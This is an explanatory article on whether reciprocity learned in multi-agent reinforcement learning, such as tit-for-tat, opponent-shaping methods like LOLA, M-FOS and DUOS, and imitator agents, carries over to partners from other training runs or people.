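# Whether Reciprocity Learned in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Generalizes to Unfamiliar Partners

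## What is learned reciprocity, and what would count as generalizing?

Reciprocity is cooperation that depends on the partner's past behavior. An agent that reciprocates helps those who have helped it and stops helping those who have not. Researchers have trained agents to reciprocate using multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Such an agent trains with a small set of partners, often copies of itself. Afterwards it may meet a copy from a different training run, a program that someone else built by another method, a partner that never cooperates, or a person. Whether it still reciprocates with these new partners depends largely on what it learned in training, and several quite different things it could have learned look like reciprocity as long as its partners stay the same.

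An agent in reinforcement learning observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase expected reward over time. The same method can be used when there are two learners. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained what they call independent learners, which treat each other as part of the environment and do not reason about what the other is learning. Each agent's environment therefore keeps changing as the other agent learns. An agent's reward does not include the other agent's welfare, so if two such agents end up cooperating, the first explanation to consider is the reward that cooperation earned them.

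### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard model of cooperation under temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff R (reward); if both defect, each gets a lower payoff P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation), the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff), the lowest. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Game theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A situation with any number of parties in which each gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

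When the same two players meet repeatedly, as in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to a defection. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. Axelrod attributed its success to a few simple features. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) lists four: it starts by cooperating, is easy to understand, retaliates, and forgives.

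How well a strategy does always depends on the partners it plays against, and this holds for trained agents too. Axelrod's tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, but it does not do well in every setting. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the reruns. But the entrants had known the result of the first tournament, and many had written programs that would do well alongside tit-for-tat; the average program cooperated on 75% of its moves. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of the intended moves at random, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came only sixteenth. The leaders were mostly programs tuned by automated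 search, which cooperated with one another and seem to have exploited weaker strategies.

### What pays against whom

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma with R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 4. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. After each round, the game had a 0.9 chance of continuing. A payoff n rounds ahead counts only if the game lasts that long, so its weight is 0.9 to the power n, and a constant payoff of x per round has an expected total of x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x.

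When a learner plays against tit-for-tat, its partner's next move depends only on the learner's last one, so the learner is always in one of two situations: the partner is about to cooperate or about to defect. That leaves three courses to compare, here with a discount factor of 0.9. Steady cooperation earns 2 a round, or 20 in all. Constant defection earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterward, because tit-for-tat defects from the second round on. Alternating, starting with defection, earns 4, −2, 4, −2 and so on, which comes to (4 − 2 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 11.6. Cooperation is therefore the best of the three by a wide margin. Against a partner that always cooperates, however, the learner does better by defecting constantly, which earns 40, than by cooperating, which earns 20.

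| The learner's play | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 11.6 | 30.5 | −9.5 |
| Always defect | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −2 |

So a pure reward-maximizer cooperates with tit-for-tat and exploits the unconditional cooperator, with no change of character in between.

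Whether cooperating with tit-for-tat maximizes reward depends on δ, the chance of another round. Cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) and constant defection earns 4, so cooperation is better when δ > 0.5. Alternating earns (4 − 2δ)/(1 − δ²), which is also less than cooperation earns when δ > 0.5. The threshold is the same because a single defection saves the learner 2 now but loses it a favor worth 4 in the next round, if there is one, and the two balance when 4δ = 2. If the game lasts fewer than two rounds on average, δ is below 0.5 and the same reward-maximizer also defects against tit-for-tat.

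The table's first column shows that always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat both earn 20 against a tit-for-tat partner. A learner trained only with that partner therefore gains nothing from being able to retaliate, and may become an unconditional cooperator. Nobody would notice until it met a constant defector, against which tit-for-tat loses 2 and unconditional cooperation loses 20.

The opposite skill is spotting a partner who never retaliates, but testing for this lowers the learner's score against partners who do. Suppose the learner defects in the first round, cooperates in the second while it observes the partner's response, and from then on cooperates if the partner retaliated and defects if not. Against tit-for-tat this earns 18.4, a loss of 1.6. Against an unconditional cooperator it earns 38.2, a gain of 18.2. In a mix of these two types, the probe raises the average score if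 more than about 8% of partners are unconditional cooperators. A reward-maximizer trained only with reciprocators has no reason to learn the probe, so it will cooperate with unconditional cooperators even though exploiting them would earn more.

### Cooperation as a course of behavior

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing one of two actions. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that in most real dilemmas, cooperativeness belongs to whole policies, comes in degrees, and takes time and skill to carry out. They introduced the sequential social dilemma, a simulated world in which players move about over many steps. To show that a world is such a dilemma, researchers choose a set of policies that count as cooperating and a set that count as defecting, play them against each other for whole episodes, and record the long-run payoffs for mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection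 (P), being exploited (S) and exploiting (T). The world qualifies if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, being exploited, and an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S), and if either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S) gives a reason to defect. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that knocks the other out for a while. Policies that seldom fire count as cooperative, with the cut-off chosen by the researcher.

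The Coin Game from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, most resembles the worked example. Two players move on a five-by-five board where coins of two colors appear, one color for each player. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Leaving that coin alone means giving up 1 to spare the partner a loss of 2, the same ratio as in the worked example. Reciprocity now requires memory, because the current board does not show who took which coins.

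*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes Cleanup, a game with five players. Apples grow in a field only while the water supply, some distance away, is reasonably clean. Waste constantly builds up in the water, cleaning it earns nothing, and each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. Each player earns more by staying in the field while someone else cleans, but if they all stay there, no apples grow.

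Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent for the Coin Game that switches between a cooperative and a selfish policy depending on how much its partner has gained by cheating, though other routes to reciprocity leave more of this to learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich's scoring method is useful for other agents too, because it separately measures what a policy earns with a copy of itself, how much less it earns against a defector than another defector would, and how much more a partner earns by cooperating with it than by cheating it. Pure cooperators earned 68 points each with their copies. Against a selfish partner, they earned 58 points less than a defector would have, and that partner earned 41 points more by cheating than by cooperating. The tit-for-tat-like agent earned 63 points with its copy. Against a defector, it earned only 16 points less than another defector would have, and its partner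 earned 33 points more by cooperating than by cheating. When a new selfish learner trained against each of these agents as a fixed partner, it learned to exploit the pure cooperator and to cooperate with the reciprocator. The worked example thus also holds for neural networks playing the Coin Game.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) seek an agent with the same three abilities: sustaining cooperation, resisting exploitation, and inducing cooperation in a partner that would otherwise defect. The pure cooperator's 68 points show that an agent with the first ability may lack the other two.

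### Testing with strangers

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play puts together agents from separate training runs. A held-out co-player is a partner the agent meets only in testing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of tests with held-out co-players, because a policy that works well against one fixed set of partners can become useless when the partners change.

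In most such tests the agent no longer learns. Its network weights are fixed, so it can react to the partner during a game only in ways its policy already includes. Calling such an agent a reward-maximizer can be misleading, because it follows habits that earned reward with its training partners rather than working out what would earn reward with a new one.

### Three explanations of a trained cooperator

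Suppose two agents cooperate almost perfectly at the end of training. One explanation is that each has learned a strategy that earns it high reward. If so, an agent should cooperate with a stranger whose conduct rewards cooperation, provided it can recognize that conduct, and defect against a defector. It should exploit an unconditional cooperator if training gave it a chance to discover that this works. It should also defect in the last round of a game of known length, because its partner can no longer retaliate. Baker notes that a learner trained against tit-for-tat in such games cooperates until the final step and then defects.

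Eccles and colleagues trained a selfish agent in Cleanup alongside four "imitators", agents with an extra reward for matching how helpful the selfish one was. The selfish agent learned to clean, because the imitators would soon have copied its neglect. The researchers then put several copies of it in the game without imitators and let them continue learning. Cleaning and collective reward fell quickly once cleaning was no longer in each agent's own interest.

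A second explanation is a shared convention. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity, such as driving on the right, that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) gives the example of robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or by swerving right. Either choice works among robots trained together, but robots from different training runs crash half the time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports more generally that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

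A social dilemma can contain a coordination problem, because there may be several ways to cooperate. In Cleanup, some agents have to clean while others eat, and the payoffs do not determine who does which. Reciprocity can make a mismatch worse, since an agent that mistakes a stranger's way of cooperating for defection will retaliate. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw something close to this when they tested an agent that defected permanently once its partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Paired with its own copy in the Coin Game, it earned 2 points, no more than a pair of outright defectors earned. Their better agent earned 63. It judged its partner by the effect on payoffs, so it did not retaliate against harmless differences.

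If convention is the explanation, scores should be high in self-play and drop in cross-play, even though the stranger is just as cooperative. The drop alone is weak evidence, though. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) notes that, even in a game where all players want the same thing, the drop shows that a convention existed but not what it was or where the players used it. The drop is weaker evidence in a social dilemma, because an agent's score can also fall when the stranger exploits it, so researchers have to examine the play to find the cause.

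The remaining explanation is a prosocial disposition, a tendency to benefit others that persists with new partners and where it brings the agent no return. Hughes and colleagues give one possible formula for it. They subtract two penalties from an agent's reward, one weighted α for falling behind others (roughly, envy) and one weighted β for getting ahead of them (roughly, guilt). In the worked example, exploiting a cooperator brings 4 while the partner gets −2, a lead of 6, so the exploiter's adjusted payoff is 4 − 6β. Cooperating with a cooperator brings 2 and no lead. If β is above one third, the agent therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, even in the last round and even if the partner could never retaliate. It still defects against a defector, because cooperating would bring −2 − 6α and defecting brings 0. Refusing to cooperate with a defector is therefore not evidence against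 a prosocial disposition.

The informative cases are those in which kindness lowers the agent's own payoff and brings no return, such as when the partner cannot retaliate, when the round is the last, or when a bystander's payoff has no effect on the agent's. Even these cases need careful interpretation. Tit-for-tat also spares an unconditional cooperator, forgoing 20 points, merely because it never defects first, and a frozen policy may do the same because it never had occasion to learn otherwise. A penalty in the training reward also doesn't guarantee that the network will act on anything like guilt in a game it has not seen, though experiments on that question are a separate topic. More than one explanation can be true at once, since an agent may follow a strategy that increases its own reward and carry it out through a convention that only its training partners share.

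### Kinds of unfamiliar partner

The least unfamiliar partner is an agent trained on the same game with the same learning method but a different random seed. If the method reliably produces reciprocators, the incentives are the same as in training, and the main risk is that the two agents have learned incompatible conventions. Research on zero-shot coordination studies this situation, in which agents trained separately by the same agreed method must coordinate the first time they meet. An agent can pass this test and still be a poor partner for other kinds of agents, since every partner in the test learned the same way it did.

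Ad hoc teamwork means working with teammates of unknown design, with nothing agreed in advance. Partners trained with another algorithm may be slower or clumsier, cooperate only partially, or punish different behavior. An agent that has only encountered competent partners can easily mistake incompetence for defection.

A constant defector's behavior is easy to interpret, so playing against one tests whether the agent protects itself. An agent that always defects passes this test perfectly, so a good result is meaningful only alongside a good result with cooperators. Baker therefore used two fixed partners, one that always defects and one that always cooperates, and in one comparison counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least once more against the defector than against the cooperator. This separates reciprocity from naive cooperation, but the agent only has to treat the unconditional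 cooperator less badly than it treats the defector. A reward-maximizer has the most to gain by exploiting that cooperator, so restraint toward it sacrifices reward, whereas retaliating against the defector does not.

People are unfamiliar in several of these ways at once, because they make mistakes, keep learning during the game, and bring conventions from outside it. Fukushima and Puphal measured reliance on conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. They compared how often a played card failed with how often it would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning. The failure rate was about 26 percentage points lower than the literal prediction for experienced human players from an online community that teaches its conventions, and about 22 points lower for the most convention-reliant of the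 trained agents. But much of the human advantage came from hints that point to a card other than the one they literally describe, which none of the agents had learned to use. An agent could therefore coordinate with every other agent in the study and still misunderstand a person's hints.

A new game can change what cooperation consists of, as well as who the partner is. Most trained agents cannot be tested this way. Leibo and colleagues note in the Melting Pot paper that a policy from one of their game worlds cannot run in another, because the observations and available actions may differ. Where the interface stays the same, a change in the payoffs or the expected length of the game can leave δ below the threshold, so that cooperation is no longer worthwhile. The number of players also matters. Morri and colleagues use only two because each player then knows who defected and can punish that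 player alone. In a five-player Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning to punish one idler also takes apples away from the other three.

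## How do reward-maximizing agents come to reciprocate?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that reciprocate can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, meaning that neither could earn more by changing only its own strategy. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and independent learners usually end up there. Researchers have avoided this outcome either by changing what an agent takes into account while it learns or by building reciprocity into the agent.

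### Why independent learners defect

A short formula from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, shows where the trouble lies. A strategy in their model consists of two numbers: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that always cooperates or always defects. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. If an agent cooperates once more than it otherwise would, it pays c, and its partner responds with r more acts of cooperation on average, each worth b. The agent gains br − c, which is positive only if r is greater than c/b. In the worked example c is 2 and b is 4, so r has to exceed one half. (Wolfe and Plotkin average payoffs over an endless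 game. If the chance of another round is δ, the condition becomes δr > c/b, which for tit-for-tat is the earlier threshold of δ > 0.5.)

The r in this formula is the partner's. An agent that follows the gradient of its own reward learns to cooperate only if its partner already reciprocates strongly, which partners rarely do at the start of training. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half in only one case in eight. Both learners therefore begin by cooperating less. If an agent reciprocated more, its partner would learn to cooperate, but an independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so its gradient does not include this benefit.

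Lerer and Peysakhovich tested how hard it is for learners to escape mutual defection. They trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 5% chance of stopping after each round. Each agent could remember the previous round, so it could play tit-for-tat and several other reciprocal strategies, and every game began as if both players had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move even in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. Memory makes reciprocity possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and learners reach it from a wider range of starting points. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, add that independent learners can find tit-for-tat if they start close enough to it, though theirs never did when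 they started from nearly random policies.

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why evolutionary models are more favorable to cooperation than models in which two agents learn only from each other. A few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors lose one round to each defector but do very well whenever they meet each other, so their strategy can spread. With only two agents, a tit-for-tat player paired with a defector has no other tit-for-tat player to meet.

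Wolfe and Plotkin found an exception in large populations. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each of which played all the others and took a step along its own payoff gradient. When all learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39 around the same average, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, which always repays cooperation and forgives about half of defections.

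In both populations, forgiveness collapsed first. When it did, the slow learners still had much of their initial tendency to reciprocate cooperation, and there were enough of them to make cooperation rewarding for everyone else. Generous tit-for-tat has an r of exactly c/b, so these agents ended up as forgiving as they could be without making defection advantageous. Selfish learning therefore does not always lead to defection, but this result depends on a large, mixed population, exact gradients and strategies described by two numbers. Most experiments with neural networks train only two or a few agents.

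### Learning with the partner's learning in view

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that adds the missing benefit to the gradient. LOLA was the first of a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, the numbers that training adjusts, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected returns. Each return depends on both sets of parameters. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. An independent learner, which Foerster and colleagues call a naive learner, takes steps of size ε up its own gradient:

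θ₁ ← θ₁ + ε ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

A LOLA agent expects its partner to take such a step too, of size η, which will change the partner's parameters by Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). It therefore maximizes its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The partner's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how agent 1 plays. LOLA differentiates through that dependence, which gives the update

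θ₁ ← θ₁ + ε ∇₁V₁ + εη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term with ε alone is the naive update. In the term with εη, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects its partner's learning. Their product moves agent 1 toward policies that steer that learning in its own favor. Foerster and colleagues drop a further term, which comes from the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁.

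Wolfe and Plotkin's formula shows why this leads toward tit-for-tat. In the worked example, the partner gains 4r − 2 from each additional act of cooperation, where r is now agent 1's reciprocity. If agent 1 ignores what its partner does, r is 0 and the partner loses 2 each time it cooperates, so it learns to defect. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, r is 1 and the partner gains 2, so it learns to cooperate. Agent 1 receives 4 each time its partner cooperates, so the added part of the update tends to raise p and lower q, moving agent 1 toward tit-for-tat, where p = 1 and q = 0. Zhao and colleagues observed in practice that LOLA always moved the agent toward cooperating if and only if its partner had just cooperated, provided that the policies started out nearly random and LOLA assumed a large enough step by the partner.

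Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a player who exploits the other gets 0 and the exploited player gets −3. These are the payoffs of the worked example, halved and then lowered by 2, so r still has to exceed one half. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost the payoff of permanent mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and, by the researchers' measure, played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the LOLA agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, the figures were −1.17 and 66%. The same measure gave naive learners about 20%, which can hardly mean cooperation, given their payoffs. The retrospective *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

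The LOLA agents remained self-interested. When paired with a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its partner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more.

In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own color, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of color. This result has not held up as well as the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original version of the game, one of which settled every tie in favor of the red player, and they concluded that nobody can reproduce the original figures. In their corrected version, a later variant of LOLA cooperated much less reliably than their own method.

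Zhao and colleagues also found that LOLA can update two neural networks differently even when they behave identically, because their parameters differ. In the same prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents that stored their policy as a table of probabilities always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but agents that used a neural network did so only 41% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues' method, proximal LOLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's behavior, whereas LOLA in effect limits how much it changes the parameters. Proximal LOLA agents with neural networks cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. They also cooperated 45% of the time after being exploited, which makes their strategy more lenient than tit-for-tat.

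### Shaping over a whole course of learning

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it assumes the partner is a naive learner even when the partner is another LOLA agent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits by treating the partner's whole course of learning as a larger game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for one complete episode of the ordinary game. The partner then updates its policy in its usual way, and the agent chooses again. The larger game ends after 100 moves, and the agent's score is its total return across all episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search can then find a good way of choosing policies, without a formula for how the partner learns.

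This method, M-FOS, learned mostly to exploit naive learners. It earned −0.51 per round, well above the −1 from mutual cooperation, while its partner earned −2.14, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative. Then it alternated between defecting and a form of extortion, and the naive learner's policy swung back and forth without settling.

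In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player extorts its partner by enforcing a fixed linear relation between their payoffs that favors itself, while the partner still earns most by cooperating. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that this is possible. In the worked example, an extorter might return three out of four acts of cooperation and never cooperate after a defection. A partner that always cooperates then earns 4 × 0.75 − 2 = 1 per round, and the extorter earns 4 − 2 × 0.75 = 2.5. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing, so a reward-maximizing partner cooperates. Extortion is still a form of reciprocity, because the extorter's r of 0.75 is above one half, but it returns cooperation less often than tit-for-tat.

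M-FOS showed the clearest case of extortion when Lu and colleagues trained it against a partner that could see its next policy and play the best response. M-FOS earned −0.71 per round, close to the −0.75 that the extorter in the example would earn on the same scale. If two such extorters meet, each repays only part of the other's cooperation until none is left, and both earn the payoff for mutual defection.

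M-FOS agents did learn tit-for-tat with each other, earning −1.01, but Lu and colleagues had to start training with only naive learners as partners and gradually replace them with M-FOS agents. An M-FOS agent trained with the evolutionary search also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. When M-FOS was trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead, it and LOLA cooperated and earned about −1 each. Whether a shaper cooperates or exploits can therefore depend on how thoroughly the training searched for an advantage.

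*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two networks of M-FOS with a single network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Khan and colleagues trained this agent, Shaper, with naive learners on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players move around a grid and collect resources. Shaper earned about 22.4 per episode and its partner 21.5, while their naive baselines earned between 5.6 and 7. In the Coin Game, however, Shaper exploited its partner, earning 4.6 while the partner earned −3.4. An agent without memory between episodes exploited its partner even more, earning 5.4. Khan and colleagues concluded that the Coin Game is a poor test of opponent shaping because simple tricks are enough to shape a learner in it.

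A more recent method makes the reciprocity visible in the learning rule. *Advantage Alignment*, by Duque and colleagues (2025), works with advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out for an agent than its average result in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. For two players, the agent learns from its own advantage plus

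βγ × (discounted sum of its own past advantages) × (the partner's advantage now)

where β sets the strength of the effect and γ is the discount factor. If play has so far gone better than expected for the agent, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If play has gone worse, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that harm the partner. The rule can be added to a standard algorithm and works with more than two agents.

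### Building reciprocity in

Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, rather than relying on it to emerge from training. They first trained two policies in self-play. Rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs produced a cooperative policy, and rewarding each agent with only its own payoff produced a selfish one. A fixed rule then switches between the two policies during play.

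The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner deviates from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, half starting from the partner's actual move and half from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average payoff is what the partner gained by deviating, and the agent adds it to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps, then returns to the cooperative one. It uses further simulations to choose a k large enough that the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained by deviating.

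Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, under some conditions on the game and without noise, a partner that knows everything about this agent earns the most reward by cooperating whenever the agent does. A partner that defects regardless still gains a little each time the agent forgives it. A higher threshold for punishment keeps the agent from punishing a partner because of errors in the simulated estimates, but it also lets a partner cheat a little without being punished.

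Besides the Coin Game, they tested the tit-for-tat agent on a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so both do best if neither ever scores. Selfish agents lost 7 points each when paired together, while paired tit-for-tat agents lost 2 each. Against a selfish agent, the tit-for-tat agent did only 1 point worse than another selfish agent would have.

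Eccles and colleagues gave some agents, called imitators, a built-in motive to reciprocate but let them learn how to do it. Each imitator receives an extra reward of −(N_imitator − N_partner)², where N measures how nice an agent's recent conduct has been, so it is penalized for being more or less nice than its partner. In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste removed in Cleanup. In the other, a network learned to estimate how much each of the partner's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future reward. Both versions give recent actions more weight than old ones, so imitators retaliate and later forgive.

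In the two-player Coin Game, both kinds of imitator led an ordinary selfish learner to take fewer of the imitator's coins, and total reward rose well above that of selfish pairs. The learned measure correctly identified the harmful behavior, assigning −0.35 to taking the imitator's coin and almost exactly zero to harmless actions. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat came closer to full cooperation than either imitator, probably because it switches sharply between two policies, which gives a learner a clearer signal.

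In five-player Cleanup, the selfish learner periodically went to clean the water, and several of the imitators joined it. The group collected far more apples than five selfish agents did. In Harvest, another five-player game, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, selfish groups stripped the field early in each episode. Groups with imitators began the same way but later learned to harvest more slowly, and their total reward recovered. When Eccles and colleagues removed the niceness reward in Cleanup and kept only the imitation of actions, the group did no better than selfish agents.

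The imitators receive a penalty when they fail to match their partner, so unlike the selfish learner, they have a reason to reciprocate even when doing so would bring them no reward in the game.

### Discovering the learning rule

LOLA's designers derived its learning rule by hand, whereas Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to find one. Their method, DUOS, separates the learning rule from the policy. After each match of the prisoner's dilemma, the rule network takes in the situations that arose, both players' actions, and the agent's own rewards, then changes the policy's chance of cooperating in each situation. Each agent starts with a random policy and has a lifetime of 100 matches, and training adjusts the rule to maximize the agent's return over that lifetime.

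At first, 40% of the training partners were copies of the agent, 40% were naive learners, 10% almost always cooperated and 10% almost always defected. Lee and colleagues then added partners trained to exploit the current rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the finished rule treated different partners very differently. After 50 matches, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds with DUOS, which itself cooperated in only 16.4%. To find out why, Lee and colleagues replayed each run with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's final policy therefore cannot explain the cooperation by itself. The way DUOS kept changing its policy pushed the naive learner to cooperate.

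DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds, and copies from different training seeds followed similar paths. But Lee and colleagues had directly encouraged this cooperation by crediting each agent in self-play with the average of the two players' payoffs, so it did not have to emerge from self-interest alone.

DUOS had the highest score in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against other shaping methods, although it earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings. It did not learn to shape in the Coin Game, where its rule was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the comparison because they could not reproduce its published results.

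### What each method needs from its partner

These methods differ most in what they must know about the partner and in what the partner has to be doing.

| Method | What it uses about the partner | The partner it is designed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA | Parameters (or a model fitted to observed actions), rewards and step size | A naive learner that updates by gradient steps |
| M-FOS | The current policy in simple games, observed play in the Coin Game | A learner like those in training, over many episodes |
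| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Rewards, plus a simulator of the game | Any partner whose cooperation has the expected effect on payoffs |
| Eccles and colleagues' imitators | Observations and actions | A learner with the same actions and payoffs as the imitator |
| DUOS | Actions seen in play | A learner that keeps adapting from match to match |

A stranger does not normally reveal its parameters, so an agent must infer a model of it from its actions. When Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA this way, the share of matching coins fell from about 80% to about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from picking up coins at random. Proximal LOLA lost much less in the same situation. Rewards are harder to infer than actions. If an agent using approximate Markov tit-for-tat is wrong about its partner's rewards, it will miscalculate both what the partner gained by cheating and how much punishment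 would deter it.

Agents that make wrong assumptions about how their partners learn can do badly even when paired with identical agents. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each prefers that the other swerve. A crash gives each driver −100. LOLA treats its partner as a naive learner that will adapt by swerving, so it drives straight. It scored 0.94 against naive learners, but two LOLA agents both drove straight and averaged −85.96 each. DUOS was less sensitive to wrong assumptions about how fast its partner learns. It came first in the prisoner's dilemma in its tournament, even though the naive learner there learned faster than any in training.

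Approximate Markov tit-for-tat does not need its partner to learn, since it rewards and punishes within a single game. But it assumes that all cooperative policies are interchangeable, so that any two work together. Eccles and colleagues point out that this fails in Cleanup, because agents there divide the labor. The niceness network in their own imitators has a related problem, because it trains on one partner's behavior and its estimates become unreliable for actions that this partner rarely takes.

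Shaping has no effect on a partner that has stopped learning. In LOLA's update, the partner's step size η is then zero, so only the naive part remains. A LOLA agent that has learned tit-for-tat can still use it against a fixed partner, because tit-for-tat responds to the partner's moves within the game. DUOS influenced the naive learner in a different way, since DUOS's final policy did not produce the same cooperation when held fixed. An agent that keeps learning among strangers also risks being exploited, as LOLA was when M-FOS pushed its payoff below that of mutual defection. Freezing the policy prevents this but leaves the agent with whatever form of reciprocity it learned from its training partners.

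## What happens when a reciprocator meets an agent from another training run?

Two reciprocators trained by the same method in separate runs usually cooperate if the game has one obvious way to do so. If it has several, and the players prefer different ones, they can fail to cooperate at all, even though each cooperates well with the partner it trained with.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found this by pairing agents from separate runs in four games. They had in mind companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without agreeing on anything beforehand. These companies would also write their own code, so their agents would differ in more than the random seed. But in the game Yokai, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found no meaningful difference between pairing agents from different seeds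 and pairing agents from different implementations of the same method.

Stastny and colleagues used two kinds of agent: LOLA, which accounts for its partner's next learning step, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which switches between a cooperative and a punishing policy. Two of their games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. The other two are bargaining problems, where the players can cooperate in several ways but disagree about which is best.

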